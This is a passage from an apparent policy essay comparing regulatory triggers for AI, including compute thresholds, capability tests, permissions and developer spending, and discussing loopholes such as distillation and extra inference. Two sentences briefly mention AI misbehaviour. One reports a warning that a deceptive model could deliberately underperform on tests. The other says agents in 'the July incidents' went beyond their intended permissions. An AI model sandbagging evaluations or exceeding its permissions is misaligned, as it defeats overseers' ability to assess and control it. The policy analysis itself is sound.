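For this model, that is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would be below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and California's for frontier models but perform as if it were above both. The 0.7 is uncertain. The studies behind it suggest anything from 0.5 to 1, which would give a result between 26 and 28.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives a more cautious estimate for most tasks. It estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, with larger savings in mathematics and coding. The gains eventually level off, and using that much compute for every answer would be very expensive. The expense matters less to someone who needs only a few answers, such as how to overcome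 one problem in making a weapon.

A developer can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and was trained with 3 percent of the compute. If frontier models could match that ratio, which is far from certain, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have a nearly equal copy trained with 6 × 10^23. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. Even with that adjustment, the copy would count as 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

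Another fix is to count inference compute as well as training compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two, which has the same form as Ord's rule. But although a model's training compute is the same for every customer, each customer can choose how long the model runs, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. As Ord points out, the law would then regulate particular uses of a dangerous object rather than the object itself.

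Officials could instead watch models while they run. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of models and finds that the technology needed for fifteen is already in commercial use. None would be adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself, and checking individual queries intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does.

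Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for an initial screening. Ord also thinks regulators need not abandon them, because models with large training budgets benefit from extra inference too, and the most capable models will probably still be among those that use the most compute. The later evidence therefore weakens the case for measuring danger by compute more than it weakens Heim and Koessler's original proposal to use compute to decide whom to examine.

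### Capability, permissions and the developer

Tests of what a model can do are more closely tied to risk than its total training compute is. They can include the extra inference compute and software tools that a real user would have, which the training total leaves out. Ord suggests setting thresholds based on what a model can do with a large inference budget, and notes that EU law would allow this but SB 53 would not.

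The main objection is that tests are expensive and easy to get wrong. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing the test doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could choose favorable tests, and that a deceptive model could deliberately do badly. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous results trigger legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for them. A law can remove that incentive by basing the duty to test on something else, such as compute.

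An AI system's autonomy and permissions determine whether its mistakes become actions. Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds people of birthdays with one that can buy things. The second might need consumer protection rules even if both use the same model. EU data protection law already has special rules for automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an engineering standard already sorts cars into six levels of automation. But a car's level is mostly fixed when it leaves the factory, while a customer can give a software agent access to a bank account in seconds. The July incidents showed that capable agents may also go beyond the permissions their developers intended.

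Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate the developer. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous year, or plans to in the current one, on research toward broadly capable AI. Company budgets change more slowly than training methods, and regulators wouldn't have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. A law on the whole company can also cover dangers that don't come from any one model. For example, a foreign government could steal a valuable training method that the company protects poorly.

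A developer might try to avoid the law by dividing $1.2 billion of research between two subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. They take more seriously the objection that smaller companies may eventually be able to build models that help people make biological weapons. They admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

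According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers.

### Eight systems and seven triggers

The table below applies generation and the six alternatives to eight systems, using these versions of the triggers:

- Generation: the system gives people new text, images, audio or video.
- Use: the law lists it, as the EU does for hiring and for non-consensual sexual images.
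- Generality: the system can do a wide range of distinct tasks.
- Compute: training took more than 10^25 FLOP.
- Capability: tests show that it could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks.
- Permissions: it can take consequential actions without approval.
- Developer: the company meets Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test.

Suppose a frontier developer makes the chatbot, which only answers questions. A large platform runs the feed and also trains frontier models. A public weather service makes the weather model, and small companies make the rest. The agent pays bills and runs on another company's frontier model. "Model" means a trigger covers that underlying model but not the small company selling the agent. A question mark means the answer is disputed or depends on details.

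| System | Generation | Use | Generality | Compute | Capability | Permissions | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier chatbot | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nudification app | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| CV classifier | No | Yes | No | No | No | ? | No |
| Video feed | No | ? | No | No | No | ? | Yes |
| Tool-using agent | ? | No | Model | Model | Model | Yes | Model |
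| Speech transcriber | ? | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Weather model | ? | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Protein-design tool | ? | No | ? | No | Yes | No | No |

Generation has the most question marks, partly because several of these systems were chosen to be hard to classify. Williams and Winters list both agents and transcription tools as generative AI. But the bill-paying agent mainly writes instructions for software, and the transcriber writes down what someone else said. The weather model and the protein tool may generate new data, though not in the forms that most laws list. China's phrase "or other content" might include them.

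Whether a law based on a list of uses covers a chatbot depends on what customers do with it and what its provider advertises. Whether it covers a recommendation feed depends on the list, since the EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders but Colorado's law leaves them out. A test based on whether a system takes consequential actions without human approval would cover a CV classifier that sends rejections automatically, but not one that ranks applicants for a recruiter. A feed also acts without approval, but people may disagree about whether choosing the next video is consequential. A test based on the developer would cover the company behind the feed because of its frontier models, but the resulting duties might have little to do with the feed.

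Whether the protein tool counts as general-purpose is disputed. Bengio and colleagues include some biological models, but the European Commission's test probably excludes them. The tool falls below the compute threshold because specialized biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, according to Heim and Koessler. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, therefore set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense, because compute may be a poor guide to what such tools can do and a low threshold would cover many more developers.

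For catastrophic risk, capability gives the best results in this table. It covers only the chatbot, the model inside the agent and the protein tool. Compute misses the protein tool, but unlike generation, it excludes the nudification app, which is very harmful but not a catastrophic risk. Compute and capability could also cover a powerful successor to V-JEPA 2 that generates no content. The second half of premise 5 is therefore false, although the table makes capability look better than it is by assuming that the tests work.

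No trigger is best for every harm. Triggers based on compute, capability or developer size all miss the nudification app and the CV classifier, while a list of uses covers both.

### Checking a trigger, and avoiding it

A trigger that fits the risk well may still be too expensive to check, or may give an answer too late.

| Trigger | Cost of checking | Earliest useful check | A way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
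| Generation | Low: look at the output | Before release | Deliver prewritten content, or sell a model that returns only probabilities |
| Use | Low for a product with one purpose, high for a general one | Before release for the stated purpose, but often after harm for other uses | Forbid the listed use in the contract while expecting customers to ignore this |
| Generality | High: nobody agrees how to count tasks | Before release, with a rough estimate before training | Sell one model as several narrow products |
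| Compute | Low: check chip records | Before training | Distill a larger model, or rely on more inference |
| Capability | High: experts must design and run tests | During training or before release | Choose easy tests |
| Permissions | Moderate: inspect settings and activity records | Before release, and again when a customer changes them | Have a person approve every action without reading it |
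| Developer | Low: check the accounts | Before training | Divide spending among related companies |

Compute and developer size are the only triggers that make it clear before training whether a law covers a system. This matters because a danger could arise during training or through internal use, and a rule that applies only at release would miss it. Both triggers are also easy to check, but they indicate the least about what a particular model can do. Even compute is becoming harder to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count the same work twice if a training run fails and has to restart from an earlier point.

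Whether a system generates content is easier to check than many other criteria, and it can be checked before harm occurs. Wang, Selbst and colleagues accept technical proxies only where neutral rules are impractical. A duty to label synthetic images nearly meets that condition, because the label has to be in place before anyone is deceived. Ease of checking is less of an advantage for catastrophic risk, because regulators can't tell whether a model is dangerous just from the fact that it writes text.

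### Giving each duty its own trigger

A legislature can use several triggers, each for the duties it suits, as Heim and Koessler proposed. Under their scheme, rules on applications would deal with problems such as bias in hiring, and duties on matters such as copyright would apply to all general-purpose models. Compute would be used to identify the models that need testing, and the test results would help determine which safeguards those models need. Ordinary civil and criminal law would apply throughout. A legislature could also use generation as a trigger, but only for duties to label content and prevent harmful content.

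Using a compute threshold to choose which models to test saves money but can miss dangerous ones. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, five of them are dangerous, and a thorough test costs $500,000. Testing every model would cost $500 million. If 20 models exceed the threshold, testing only those would cost $10 million, but they might include only three of the dangerous ones. Adding 30 specialized biological models would raise the cost to $25 million and might find a fourth. Officials would still miss the fifth, so they would also need the power to order a test when they had another reason for concern.

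How a law combines triggers also matters. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests investigating thresholds based jointly on compute and test results. If a model had to exceed both thresholds before any duty applied, a developer could avoid the law by not testing. A law could prevent this by making high compute trigger a duty to test, and dangerous results trigger further duties.

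Critics usually object that layers overlap and that small companies suffer most. For example, a ten-person company might use another company's frontier model in a hiring tool that interviews applicants in a synthetic voice and ranks their answers. It would have to label the voice and meet the rules on hiring, while the frontier developer would be responsible for testing the model for dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that use-based rules can force companies to answer technical questions that even AI researchers find difficult, which may discourage those companies from using AI at all. Layers can reduce this burden if the frontier developer has to supply the answers, but they add to it if each regulator wants a separate assessment of the same product.

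Exempting small companies from every duty would remove the burden on them, but also much of the protection. The nudification app and the CV classifier in the table both come from small companies, and a company with few staff can harm thousands of people with either one. The exemption makes more sense for duties on frontier models, because few small companies can afford to train one.

Simpler duties may help small companies more than exemptions would. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (*From Principles to Rules*, 2024) explain that specific rules give companies more certainty than broad principles but go out of date sooner. They recommend starting with principles for frontier developers, partly because they assume those companies can handle the uncertainty. A ten-person company may not have a lawyer to work out what "appropriate transparency" means, so an exact instruction about which label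 to put on an audio file would probably cost it less, even if the instruction changes every few years.
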